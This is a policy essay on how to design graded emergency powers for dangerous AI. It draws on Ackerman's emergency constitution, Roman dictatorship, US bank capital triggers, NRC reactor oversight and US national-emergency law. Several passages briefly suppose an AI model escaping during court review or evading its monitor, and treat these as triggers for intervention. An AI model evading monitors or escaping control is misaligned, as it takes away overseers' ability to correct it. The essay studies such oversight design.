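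Critics of Posner and Vermeule's case for deference answer that secrecy makes it easy to exploit, because nobody else can test the claim of danger. Ackerman notes that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, declared an emergency in the 1970s after a court had found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing. A defender of deference could reply that judges seldom stand up to the executive in a crisis, so early review takes time and protects few people. Ackerman partly agrees. He thinks courts should leave the first declaration alone except in egregious cases, because a country reeling from an attack cannot wait for a serious hearing. He disagrees with Posner and Vermeule about the months that follow.

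The case for deferring to the executive is weaker for AI in one respect, because it depends on the executive knowing more than anyone else, and the developer usually knows most about a frontier model. Officials may still need to act quickly, and the details of a dangerous capability may have to stay secret, but independent testers with security clearances could examine the evidence without publishing it. The need for speed is therefore a reason to defer to the executive for a few days, but hardly on the technical question of whether the model is dangerous.

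### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic gave one man enormous power in a crisis but did not let him decide that there was a crisis. As Ackerman describes it, the Senate could propose a dictatorship to the two consuls, who were the ordinary chief executives, and one or both of them then appointed the dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served at most six months and could not be reappointed. He depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Romans named about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none stayed past his term.

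The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino draw on the Roman dictatorship for the principle that the body that declares an emergency should not be the one that uses the emergency powers. Ackerman objects that the Roman system depended on aristocrats who took turns in office, and that a modern country would be foolish to replace an experienced leader during a crisis. This is a good objection to appointing a dictator, but not to the principle itself, because a legislature can declare the emergency and leave the elected executive to manage it. Ackerman's own plan does roughly this after the first week.

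For AI, a technical institute might certify that a model had met the trigger, and a government department would then choose the measure. This division would do little to limit the department's power if the department appointed the institute's head and could dismiss him at will, or if it controlled what evidence the institute saw. Rome's rules also depended on people being willing to respect them. More than a century after the dictatorship had fallen out of use, Sulla and then Caesar took the title of dictator without its six-month limit.

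### What each check costs

These theories yield eight checks that lawmakers could attach to a rung. The delays below are rough estimates for an urgent AI case.

| Check | Error it mainly reduces | Delay before officials can act |
|---|---|---|
| One body declares the danger, another uses the power | Abuse | Hours to days |
| Two bodies must approve the same order | False alarm and abuse | Days, or about a week for a legislature |
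| A court must approve first | False alarm and abuse | Hours if the judge hears only the government, weeks for a full hearing |
| A court reviews the order afterwards | Abuse, and false alarms that are still in force | None |
| Sunset clause | Abuse and false alarms that drag on | None at the start, but each renewal takes time |
| Published reasons | Abuse and weakly supported false alarms | Hours to write them |
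| Compensation | False alarm | None in law, though officials may hesitate over the cost |
| Personal liability | Abuse | None in law, though officials may hesitate for their own sake |

Even a short delay in containing a dangerous AI model can add substantial risk. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing irreversible harm on each day until officials contain it. Waiting a day for a judge's approval adds 1 percentage point to the risk, and waiting a week for a legislature's adds nearly 7. If the chance is instead 1 percent a year, waiting a week adds only about 0.02 points, and officials have little justification for acting without approval.

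Requiring leaders to seek advice before they use emergency powers can cause less delay than requiring them to get approval. The French president can declare an emergency alone, but has to consult the constitutional court, which publishes its opinion. He may ignore the opinion, though doing so would cause him some political damage. A technical panel could advise on an emergency AI order in the same way within a day or so, while officials took the first steps.

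A sunset clause needs a rule to stop officials from reissuing the order, as the Interior Department did with its drilling ban. Ackerman foresaw that police might release prisoners and immediately arrest them again. He would allow a second arrest only on new evidence and under the normal rules of criminal law. A similar rule for AI could require new evidence of danger before officials renewed a lapsed order under another name.

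Officials can often give reasons without publishing them at once. In Ackerman's plan, a prosecutor must state the grounds for each detention to a judge almost immediately, in private if necessary, although the detainee cannot challenge them for 45 to 60 days. This creates a record of what officials claimed to know at the time, which the detainee can later use against them if they invented it. An emergency order on AI development could work the same way, with sensitive details sealed until a set date.

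Ackerman would also compensate every innocent detainee and charge the cost to the security services' own budgets. Agencies would then have a reason to find their mistakes quickly. For AI, compensation might also reduce missed dangers, because a developer that expects payment for a mistaken halt has less reason to hide an alarming test result. To avoid rewarding recklessness, a government could recover the payment from a developer that had concealed evidence, just as Ackerman would pay all detainees promptly and recover the money from those later convicted. Charging a small AI office the full cost of a halt could be a mistake, since one large claim might use up its budget and discourage it from acting again.

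Personal liability has a similar drawback. Ackerman reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as an inspector having a neighbour locked up out of spite, and would give honest officials wide discretion. If officials had to pay for good-faith mistakes about AI, they would probably wait too long for evidence of danger. Gross accepts more of the risk that officials will act too late, because he wants them to hesitate before they break the law. The case for making them hesitate is weaker when they are using a power the law gives them.

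### When review comes too late

Reviewing an emergency order after the fact is attractive because it does not delay the government's initial response. It works well if the court can restore what the order took away. A developer that wins its case can restart a paused training run from a saved copy, and the government can compensate it for the lost weeks. But a court cannot restore a model whose files officials have deleted, make trade secrets confidential again after officials have passed them to a rival, or revive a small company that went bankrupt while waiting for its hearing.

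Money may be a poor substitute. Congress gave the surviving Japanese American internees $20,000 each in compensation in 1988, more than forty years after their release. Ackerman calculates that this was equivalent to paying them $3.36 per day of a two-year detention in 1945. Most internees who died before 1988 received nothing, and neither did their children.

An irreversible measure can also weaken court review. If officials delete a model, they may destroy the best evidence of whether it was dangerous, leaving the court to rely on their account. They may also act more carelessly if they know that a court can criticise their actions but cannot undo them. If the state takes custody of a very capable model, officials might use it to gain enough power to ignore a later ruling against them.

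Prior approval is therefore most valuable for measures that nobody can reverse. But waiting for it can also cause irreversible harm if the model escapes while a judge is reviewing the case. Officials can often avoid this problem by splitting the order in two. They could immediately stop the training run for seven days and lock the saved copy so that neither they nor the company could open it alone, then ask a court for permission before deleting anything. Thieves could still target the stored copy, so the court would have to decide quickly.

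## How graded intervention has worked in banking and nuclear safety

Designers of an escalation ladder must decide how much discretion officials should have once a danger appears. Responsive regulation gives officials a lot, while US banking law gives them less because it requires regulators to act when a bank's finances fall below set levels. US nuclear inspectors follow a published table that links a reactor's safety record to the government's response. The banking and nuclear systems have both operated for at least 25 years, long enough to show what fixed triggers can do and where they fail.

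### Why Congress limited bank regulators' discretion

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits, so its fund pays when a failed bank's assets cannot cover them. Many American savings institutions failed during the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, and critics blamed regulators for acting too late. A regulator has reasons to wait, because a troubled bank may recover and closing it makes the loss public. But if the bank keeps losing money, the fund will pay more in the end.

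The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. In about half the cases, the process neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the shortage. In testimony that year, GAO added that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases, and that banks were more likely to improve when regulators did. Regulators may have been tougher with banks they thought could recover, so the comparison doesn't prove that stronger action caused the improvement.

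GAO proposed "tripwires" that would force regulators to respond to specific unsafe practices. In 1991 Congress passed a law with two parts. Section 38, known as prompt corrective action, required regulators to respond but tied the response to a bank's capital. Section 39 covered management, pay, earnings and asset quality, but amendments in 1994 gave regulators considerable freedom over when to use it.

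### Prompt corrective action, step by step

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the insurance fund. Regulators compare capital with the bank's assets in several ways. The risk-based ratios give riskier assets more weight, while the leverage ratio uses average total assets. Tier 1 capital, the most reliable kind, is mainly the owners' equity. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the following thresholds for 2011.

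| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

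A bank has to pass all three tests to reach either of the top two categories. A bank with 9 percent total capital, 6 percent Tier 1 capital and a leverage ratio of 3.5 percent is therefore undercapitalized.

The law, published in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, sets out the duties at each step. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to act on it. Without an accepted plan, the bank generally may not grow, buy another company, open a branch or start a new line of business. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, with liability capped at 5 percent of the bank's assets.

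If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalized, the regulator must take at least one stronger measure. It may order the bank to sell shares, shrink, stop a risky activity or dismiss directors. By default, the regulator must require a share sale or merger, restrict dealings with affiliated companies and limit the interest rates the bank pays, unless it determines that a particular measure would not help. Senior executives cannot receive bonuses without the regulator's approval.

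The same treatment applies to an undercapitalized bank that fails to submit or carry out an acceptable plan. Unlike the enforcement pyramid, the law thus has separate triggers for danger and for failure to cooperate.

When a bank becomes critically undercapitalized, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes control and sells the bank or winds it up. If the FDIC agrees, the regulator may instead appoint a conservator, or take another course if it documents why that would work better. Permission to take another course lapses after a further 90 days unless the regulator makes a new determination. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category. The only exception at that stage requires, among other things, that the bank have positive net worth and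 that the heads of the regulator and the FDIC certify that it is viable.

These deadlines limit how long officials can legally do nothing, unlike a sunset clause, which limits how long an intervention can last. Congress chose this arrangement because it feared delay more than excessive force. The law's main review provision has the same emphasis, since it requires an inspector general to investigate when a failed bank causes a large loss to the insurance fund but not when regulators restrict a bank unnecessarily.

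Regulators have some discretion to be stricter than the thresholds require. If they find that a bank is in an unsafe condition, they can generally treat it as if it were one category lower, after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A dismissed executive can also petition for reinstatement, and the agency must hold a hearing within 30 days. These checks apply only to individual decisions, so a bank cannot use them to dispute whether 4 percent was the right threshold.

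### What happened when many banks failed

Few banks failed between the mid-1990s and 2007, so the financial crisis was the first serious test of the system. GAO followed 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010. By then, 270 had failed, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. Only the remaining 30, about 5 percent, were open and no longer in trouble.

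All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without first falling into those categories. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that prompt corrective action was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

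The system may still have helped despite these figures. The economy was collapsing, and regulators told GAO that they had not designed the system for such a rapid decline. Some banks may also have avoided trouble by holding extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and the failure figures would not include them. Regulators also valued the 90-day rule because it gave them a plan for closing a bank when they faced pressure to spare it. The rule gave potential buyers time to examine the bank too, which raised their bids.

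Still, regulators had little time to use the lower rungs. Nearly half the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Of the 270, 108 skipped the first rung because they were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when they entered the process.

Regulators had known about many of these problems much earlier. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, 82.5 percent had appeared on a watch or review list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Regulators often did little in response. In a sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. For later failures, the share fell to about 22 percent.

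GAO also tested whether other measures could have triggered intervention earlier. In early 2006, loans in serious arrears and similar assets made up 0.72 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 0.52 percent at healthy banks. Two years later, the figures were 4.54 and 1.25 percent. A model that combined capital with earnings, loan quality, available cash and loan concentration identified many of the banks that the capital trigger missed. As of early 2008, it estimated that those banks had an average 20 percent chance of failing within a year, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks.

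A 20 percent chance of failure within a year is a serious warning, but if the estimate was accurate, a rule that intervened at that level would affect about four surviving banks for every one that failed. Some of the survivors might still benefit, but others would face intervention they didn't need. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 favored changing the system, but they disagreed about how. Higher capital thresholds would catch more troubled banks but also more healthy ones, while new triggers would be harder to design.

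### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without first triggering the capital rules that force regulators to act. Its assets had grown by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, and it had put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of these losses remained on paper, and its holding company still had a main capital ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, higher than the average for banks of similar size. The bank also relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit, which customers are more likely to withdraw when they are worried.

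Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal regulator, had already issued it 68 formal findings from 2018 to early 2023, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Findings requiring immediate attention rose from none in 2019 to two in 2020, five in 2021 and six in 2022. In 2021 the examiners reported basic weaknesses in the bank's tests of whether it could meet withdrawals during a crisis. Federal Reserve officials later told GAO that the bank had three times as many open concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group.

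The San Francisco Fed downgraded the bank in June 2022, according to an earlier GAO review cited by ABA Banking Journal (2023). Officials began an informal enforcement action that summer but had not finished it when the bank failed about eight months later. The FDIC first estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $20 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later estimated it at $16.1 billion, as quoted by beSpacific.

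The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors, but also concluded that its own supervisors had failed to act forcefully enough. Their escalation procedures listed ten factors to consider, including the number and importance of open concerns, but did not specify how many concerns were too many or which ones were important enough to require action. In November 2024, GAO added that the Federal Reserve lacked an enforceable standard for corporate governance and risk management under section 39, which may also have delayed stronger action.

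Federal Reserve officials defended the looser procedures, arguing that examiners need to adapt to each bank and to new risks. They have a point, since a checklist based on the last crisis may miss the next one, but discretion also makes it easy to postpone an unpleasant decision. The Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, has recommended rules that set a minimum response, with discretion for supervisors to go further.

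Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, had a similar history. In 2018 the FDIC made several recommendations about the bank's access to cash, and they were still unresolved when it failed. The agency took formal enforcement action only the day before the failure. GAO had recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers for intervention based on something other than capital. The regulators set up a working group but decided not to ask Congress for such triggers. The Federal Reserve also proposed a rule on early intervention in 2012 but never finished it.

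These cases show a serious flaw in how the system divided rules from discretion. Regulators were required to act only when a bank's capital fell too low, which happened late, and they were free to wait when other measures gave earlier warning.

### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, the process divides performance into seven "cornerstones" covering reactor safety, radiation protection and security. Plant owners report nearly twenty performance indicators each quarter, and NRC inspectors add their own findings.

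Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, each inspection finding receives a color: Green for very low safety significance, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. Indicators have fixed thresholds, and crossing one can have the same consequences as an inspection finding. The results place each reactor in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix.

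| Column | What typically puts a reactor there | Who provides the added oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | All results are Green | Nobody beyond the usual inspectors |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or two White results | The NRC's regional office |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One degraded cornerstone | The NRC's regional office |
| 4. Multiple or Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two degraded cornerstones at once, or one that stays degraded while other problems remain open | NRC headquarters as well |
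| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC judges the plant's overall performance unacceptable | NRC headquarters as well |

A cornerstone is degraded if it has three simultaneous White results or one Yellow result. A plant with two White findings in emergency preparedness, for example, is in column 2. A third would degrade that cornerstone and move the plant to column 3. If the cornerstone stayed degraded for more than five consecutive quarters and the plant had a fourth White result in any area, the plant would move to column 4. The NRC's responses range from meetings and additional inspections to an order to shut down.

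A plant cannot leave a column just by waiting, because inspectors must successfully complete a supplemental inspection before they close the finding that put it there. An NRC region that wants to respond more or less strictly than the matrix prescribes needs approval from the agency's top staff official, who must tell the commissioners. The NRC also publishes its assessment letters, apart from some security information, so residents can see whether the agency followed the matrix.

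On the lower rungs, an undercapitalized bank faces limits on what it can do, while a reactor with a few problems mainly faces closer inspection. Inspection should make later decisions more accurate, because it gives officials more evidence about whether they need the next step. It also suits cases where a false alarm is likely, since an unnecessary inspection is far less disruptive than an unnecessary shutdown.

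The process is also less formulaic than its colors make it look. A financial ratio is calculated, but someone has to judge how serious an inspection finding is before assigning it a color. The NRC makes that judgment through a written procedure and then applies the response the matrix prescribes. An official who wants to be lenient therefore has to argue that the problem is less serious, rather than simply ignore it.

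### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio exposed a weakness early. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, all the plant's results were Green in the first quarter of 2002, and the NRC believed it was the best-performing reactor in the Midwest. The plant shut down that same quarter. Leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

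The workers found the damage before the lining gave way, so there was no accident. But the Action Matrix played no part in the discovery. The corrosion had not yet disrupted the plant enough to turn an indicator White, and inspectors had not made a serious finding about it. A Green result meant only that nobody had found a serious problem, so the plant could still be unsafe.

The capital measure at Silicon Valley Bank had a similar weakness, but bank examiners had recorded the important problems and were too slow to act on them. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's assessment system did not detect the problem at all. A stricter rule about when to escalate might have helped at the bank, but it would have made no difference at the reactor without better inspection.

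The Union of Concerned Scientists considers the process better than the one it replaced, partly because it checks separate areas of performance more often. The NRC's manual now also includes a way to spot patterns in minor findings, which can reveal a weakness before it causes a serious failure. For example, if six findings in a year share an underlying cause in human performance or problem-solving, inspectors record a theme. If the theme appears in three consecutive assessment letters, it becomes a formal issue for follow-up.

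### Less inspection from 2026

The US government is now reducing the inspections this system relies on. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its oversight process and security rules to cut unnecessary burdens. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a smaller program. Together with changes made in 2025 and others then proposed for security, it reduces routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC justified the cuts by citing 25 years of safe operation, improved performance and better technology.

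The commissioners also changed the test for whether a problem is important enough to record. In *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects fewer documented findings of very low significance. That would spare inspectors some minor paperwork, but the NRC also uses those findings to spot patterns. If the NRC keeps the same numerical thresholds for themes, fewer plants may reach them even if their performance has not improved.

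In April the commissioners also approved changes to security drills. By 2028, the NRC will stop leading the exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. Plant owners will run them while the NRC observes (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). This will give owners more control over tests of their own performance.

The March decision concerned routine inspections and the recording of findings, not the steps of the Action Matrix. But it can still reduce the evidence used to move a plant up those steps. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance each quarter of finding a hidden fault, and that chance falls in proportion to their hours. A 38 percent cut in hours would reduce it to 12.4 percent and lengthen the average time to find the fault from five quarters to about eight. The effect would be smaller if the NRC mainly cut inspections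 that rarely found anything.

The NRC's safety record is reasonable evidence that plants need less inspection than they did in 2000. But the record comes from years with more inspection, and some of the improvement may have depended on those inspections. An NRC employee told CNN before the vote that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants themselves had missed. Any harm from the cuts could take years to appear in the safety record, so it is a lagging indicator too.

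### Why an automatic trigger can still be late

The two systems share three features that a graded system for AI could copy. Officials set triggers before they know which company will cross them, they measure performance regularly, and crossing a trigger requires a response. These features make it harder for a company to persuade officials not to act. They also give some protection against abuse, because officials who single out a company have to explain why its results differ from those of others.

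None of this helps if the measure changes too late. A lagging indicator is one that worsens only after the underlying problem is well advanced. For a trigger to prevent harm, the following has to hold:

delay before the indicator crosses the threshold + time to decide + time for the response to work < time until serious harm

Suppose a bank's bad loans will ruin it in twelve months. If its capital takes ten months to fall below the threshold for intervention and a rescue takes another three, the rescue comes a month late even if the regulator decides at once. A compulsory response can't prevent this, because it shortens only the time to decide. An indicator that crossed its threshold after four months would leave five months to spare.

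An earlier trigger is the obvious remedy, but it is more likely to produce false alarms. Companies may also learn to keep one measure healthy while the danger grows elsewhere. FDIC officials also told GAO that the warning signs from one banking crisis may be irrelevant to the next. Using several indicators would make the trigger harder to evade and less dependent on the last crisis, but officials would find it harder to explain why a particular company had crossed it.

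The FDIC has adopted a simpler rule based on time. Since August 2023, its examiners have had to consider enforcement action if a serious concern remains uncorrected, or recurs, at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who recommends against escalation must justify this in writing to regional managers. The FDIC also told GAO that it planned to make escalation the expected response. Under the 2023 rule, examiners would have had to consider action against Signature Bank as early as 2019, though they might still have decided against it.

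### Where AI is different

Regulators broadly accept certain imperfect measures of risk for banks and reactors, but AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. Counts of harmful incidents are easy to understand but lag behind the danger. Tests of what a model can do may give earlier warning, but a high score does not show how likely the model is to cause harm, and a low score may reflect a poor test. A fixed trigger based on one score could therefore both respond late, as in the bank system, and give false reassurance, as at Davis-Besse.

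The NRC's method of grading findings seems easier to transfer to AI. A technical panel could judge whether a model's evasion of its monitor was minor, substantial or severe, and each grade could carry a minimum response fixed in advance. Companies would lobby over the grade, so the panel would have to be independent and publish its reasons. But officials could no longer accept that an incident was severe and then do nothing.

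Intervention thresholds would also be harder to test for AI because there are so few frontier developers. GAO could test which measures had predicted bank failure by comparing 295 failed banks with thousands that survived. AI officials have only a handful of companies and no comparable set of disasters to study, so they could not estimate a threshold's error rate with any confidence. They would also be under pressure to spare a leading company. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive financial assistance or extra time. This pressure may make a compulsory response more valuable for AI, even though its threshold would be less reliable.

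AI also changes too quickly for the pace of bank and nuclear regulation. The bank capital thresholds stayed the same from 1992 until at least 2011. Reactor owners report their indicators every quarter, but a frontier model may gain new abilities in that time, and a test that was hard in January may be useless by December. AI thresholds would need frequent revision, with expiry dates to force officials to review them. Each revision would give companies another chance to weaken the rules, so the old threshold should probably stay in force past its expiry date until officials replace it.

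Time-based triggers avoid some of these problems because they don't require an agreed measure of danger. A developer whose model had evaded its monitor might have seven days to explain why. If the developer could not, outside testing would begin automatically, and officials who wanted to delay it would have to record their reasons. This would help with problems that were known but unresolved, as at Silicon Valley Bank, but it would not reveal hidden ones and would be too slow for a danger that could become irreversible within hours.

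## The record of emergency powers and public alert levels

Emergency laws, unlike banking law, set deadlines for officials to stop intervening. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after one year unless the president renews it. Presidents usually do, and some emergencies have lasted for decades.

### How an American emergency begins and continues

Congress passed the Act after a Senate committee found in 1973 that four old emergencies were still in force. The oldest dated from the bank failures of 1933, and together they kept about 470 special legal provisions available to the president.

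To declare an emergency now, the president issues a proclamation or executive order, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the government's official journal. He must also name the laws whose powers he intends to use. The Act does not define an emergency, so in practice he decides whether there is one. The Act does not set out the powers either. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that they come from many other laws, including one on dumping garbage at sea.

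Renewal takes even less effort. The president needs no new evidence to publish a notice, in the ninety days before the anniversary, that the emergency will continue. CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* reproduces the 2024 notice for the emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The stated reason for another year is that the terrorist threat continues.

Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president for signature. That changed in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, had persuaded immigration officials not to deport him, but the House of Representatives alone voted to overrule them. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through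 both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going. Ackerman's proposal would require rising majorities to renew an emergency, so 21 senators could end one after about six months by voting against renewal.

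In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the votes to override him. A second attempt by Congress that autumn also failed. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office.

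The Act also sets deadlines meant to guarantee a vote on any resolution to end an emergency, but a majority can avoid them. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no day in the rest of its session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against the emergencies Trump had declared on 1 February, which stopped the deadlines from running out. Ackerman's automatic lapse would be harder to evade.

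### How long emergencies last

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations. Judging by their declaration and renewal dates, 47 were in force on 24 June 2026. Of these, 24 were more than eleven years old, and ten dated from 2001 or earlier. The oldest was declared over Iran in November 1979. Trump declared eleven of the 91 between January 2025 and January 2026. Biden declared eleven in four years, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*.

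A long-running emergency may still be justified. Most of those in force freeze property or restrict dealings with foreign governments and groups, and some of the disputes behind them have lasted for decades. Presidents have also ended emergencies, including one over Côte d'Ivoire after ten years and one over Zimbabwe after twenty-one. But it is hard to call a measure that lasts this long an emergency measure, and Congress could have written most of these sanctions into ordinary law.

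Some renewals look like habit. In 2014 President Obama ended the substantive provisions of an emergency over Iraq but left the emergency in place, and presidents were still renewing it annually as of May 2026. Another emergency, over Iran, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House had issued the previous renewal early and the next one late, but the president continued it anyway. The Brennan Center records only one emergency that ended by joint resolution, the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023. President Biden signed that resolution, so Congress did not have to override a veto.

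Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem", in which laws set detailed rules for starting an emergency but weak ones for ending it. The American rules for ending an emergency are clear enough, but they are weak because they let the official who holds the power decide whether to keep it. The repeated votes Ackerman proposes would prevent this.

### What courts have stopped

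In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute gave him this power, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947. The companies sued, and less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that it was unlawful.

Justice Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*, wrote a separate opinion that lawyers still use to judge presidential power. He distinguished three situations, which would apply to an AI order roughly as follows.

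| What Congress has done | The president's power | An order to halt AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | A statute gives him power to order a halt |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain | No statute deals with halts |
| Opposed the action, expressly or by implication | At its weakest | Congress has considered such a power and rejected it |

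Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last category. He also warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", because leaders who have them will find reasons to use them.

Under his categories, an AI emergency law can limit officials, but it also puts their orders on the strongest legal footing. A company would probably have a better chance in court against an order with no statute behind it than against one issued under a vaguely worded emergency law. Lawmakers therefore have to write the limits into the statute, because they cannot count on judges to add them later.

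Judges can still hold officials to the words of the law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president regulate imports and other foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, again by six to three, that IEEPA does not authorize them (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that a power to regulate imports does not necessarily include it (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*).

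The ruling came about a year after the first of these tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and within hours of the ruling it imposed replacement tariffs under section 122 of a 1974 trade law. The ruling did make some difference, because the replacements expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

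The Court had ruled on what the president could do in an emergency but not on whether trade deficits were an emergency, and in March Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. As with the drilling ban after Deepwater Horizon, the government tried again after challengers won in court. A developer in such a case would often argue first about the wording of an old law, as might happen when officials apply export-control law to an AI model.

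### What comparisons between countries show

The American list shows how long emergencies last but not whether strong powers save lives in a crisis. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) looked for evidence in natural disasters, which governments do not choose. They examined up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, using only years in which a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand, for a total of up to 1,511 country-year observations.

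They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on two measures. One was how easily the government could declare an emergency, which depended on who could declare it, who had to agree and what events counted. The other was how much power the government then gained, such as power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They then estimated an equation of this form:

log(deaths) = constant + a × log(people affected) + b × ease of declaring + c × powers gained + other factors

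The other factors included population, income, type of government and the previous year's deaths. The estimate of c was positive, at about 0.81 with a standard error of 0.30, though it should be negative if strong emergency powers help governments save lives. A country one standard deviation higher on the scale of powers would have about 16 percent more deaths from a disaster affecting the same number of people. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the association. The overall ease of declaring an emergency had no significant association with deaths.

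Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, and they treat their estimates as causal. Their result that the association was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency makes this doubtful, because powers that nobody has invoked can hardly slow a rescue. Governments declared an emergency in only 23 percent of the observations. Constitutions that favor the executive may instead be a sign of something else, such as officials who face little criticism when they prepare badly.

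The study found no tendency for disaster-prone countries to have adopted stronger powers. That rules out one alternative explanation but not the others, since constitutions were not assigned to countries at random. The number of people affected is also an imperfect measure of severity, because a well-run government can reduce that number by evacuating people early.

The evidence on rights is weaker than the summary of Bjørnskov and Voigt's paper suggests. They conclude that basic rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare, but in their main table the individual estimates linking ease of declaration to two indexes of rights are not statistically significant. They also describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. One found less repression in countries with emergency clauses in their constitutions, while the other found more abuses where those clauses constrained the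 executive more tightly.

Governments sometimes break their own emergency rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) compiled 853 declarations and judged 115, or 13 percent, to be unlawful. A government could break the rules by declaring an emergency improperly, exceeding its powers during one, or keeping it going past the constitutional limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. A later version of the study with the same title (2024) also found that unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

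Unexpectedly, declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. This doesn't necessarily mean that requiring approval makes governments behave worse, because each added requirement is another rule they can break, and a country with few rules may look more lawful than it deserves. But the finding does suggest that some governments skip the procedure when it is demanding.

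The pandemic reversed part of the pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies in 2020 and 2021, and that countries with a stronger rule of law were at higher risk. A government with a good record in normal times may therefore still break its rules in an unfamiliar crisis, such as a serious AI incident.

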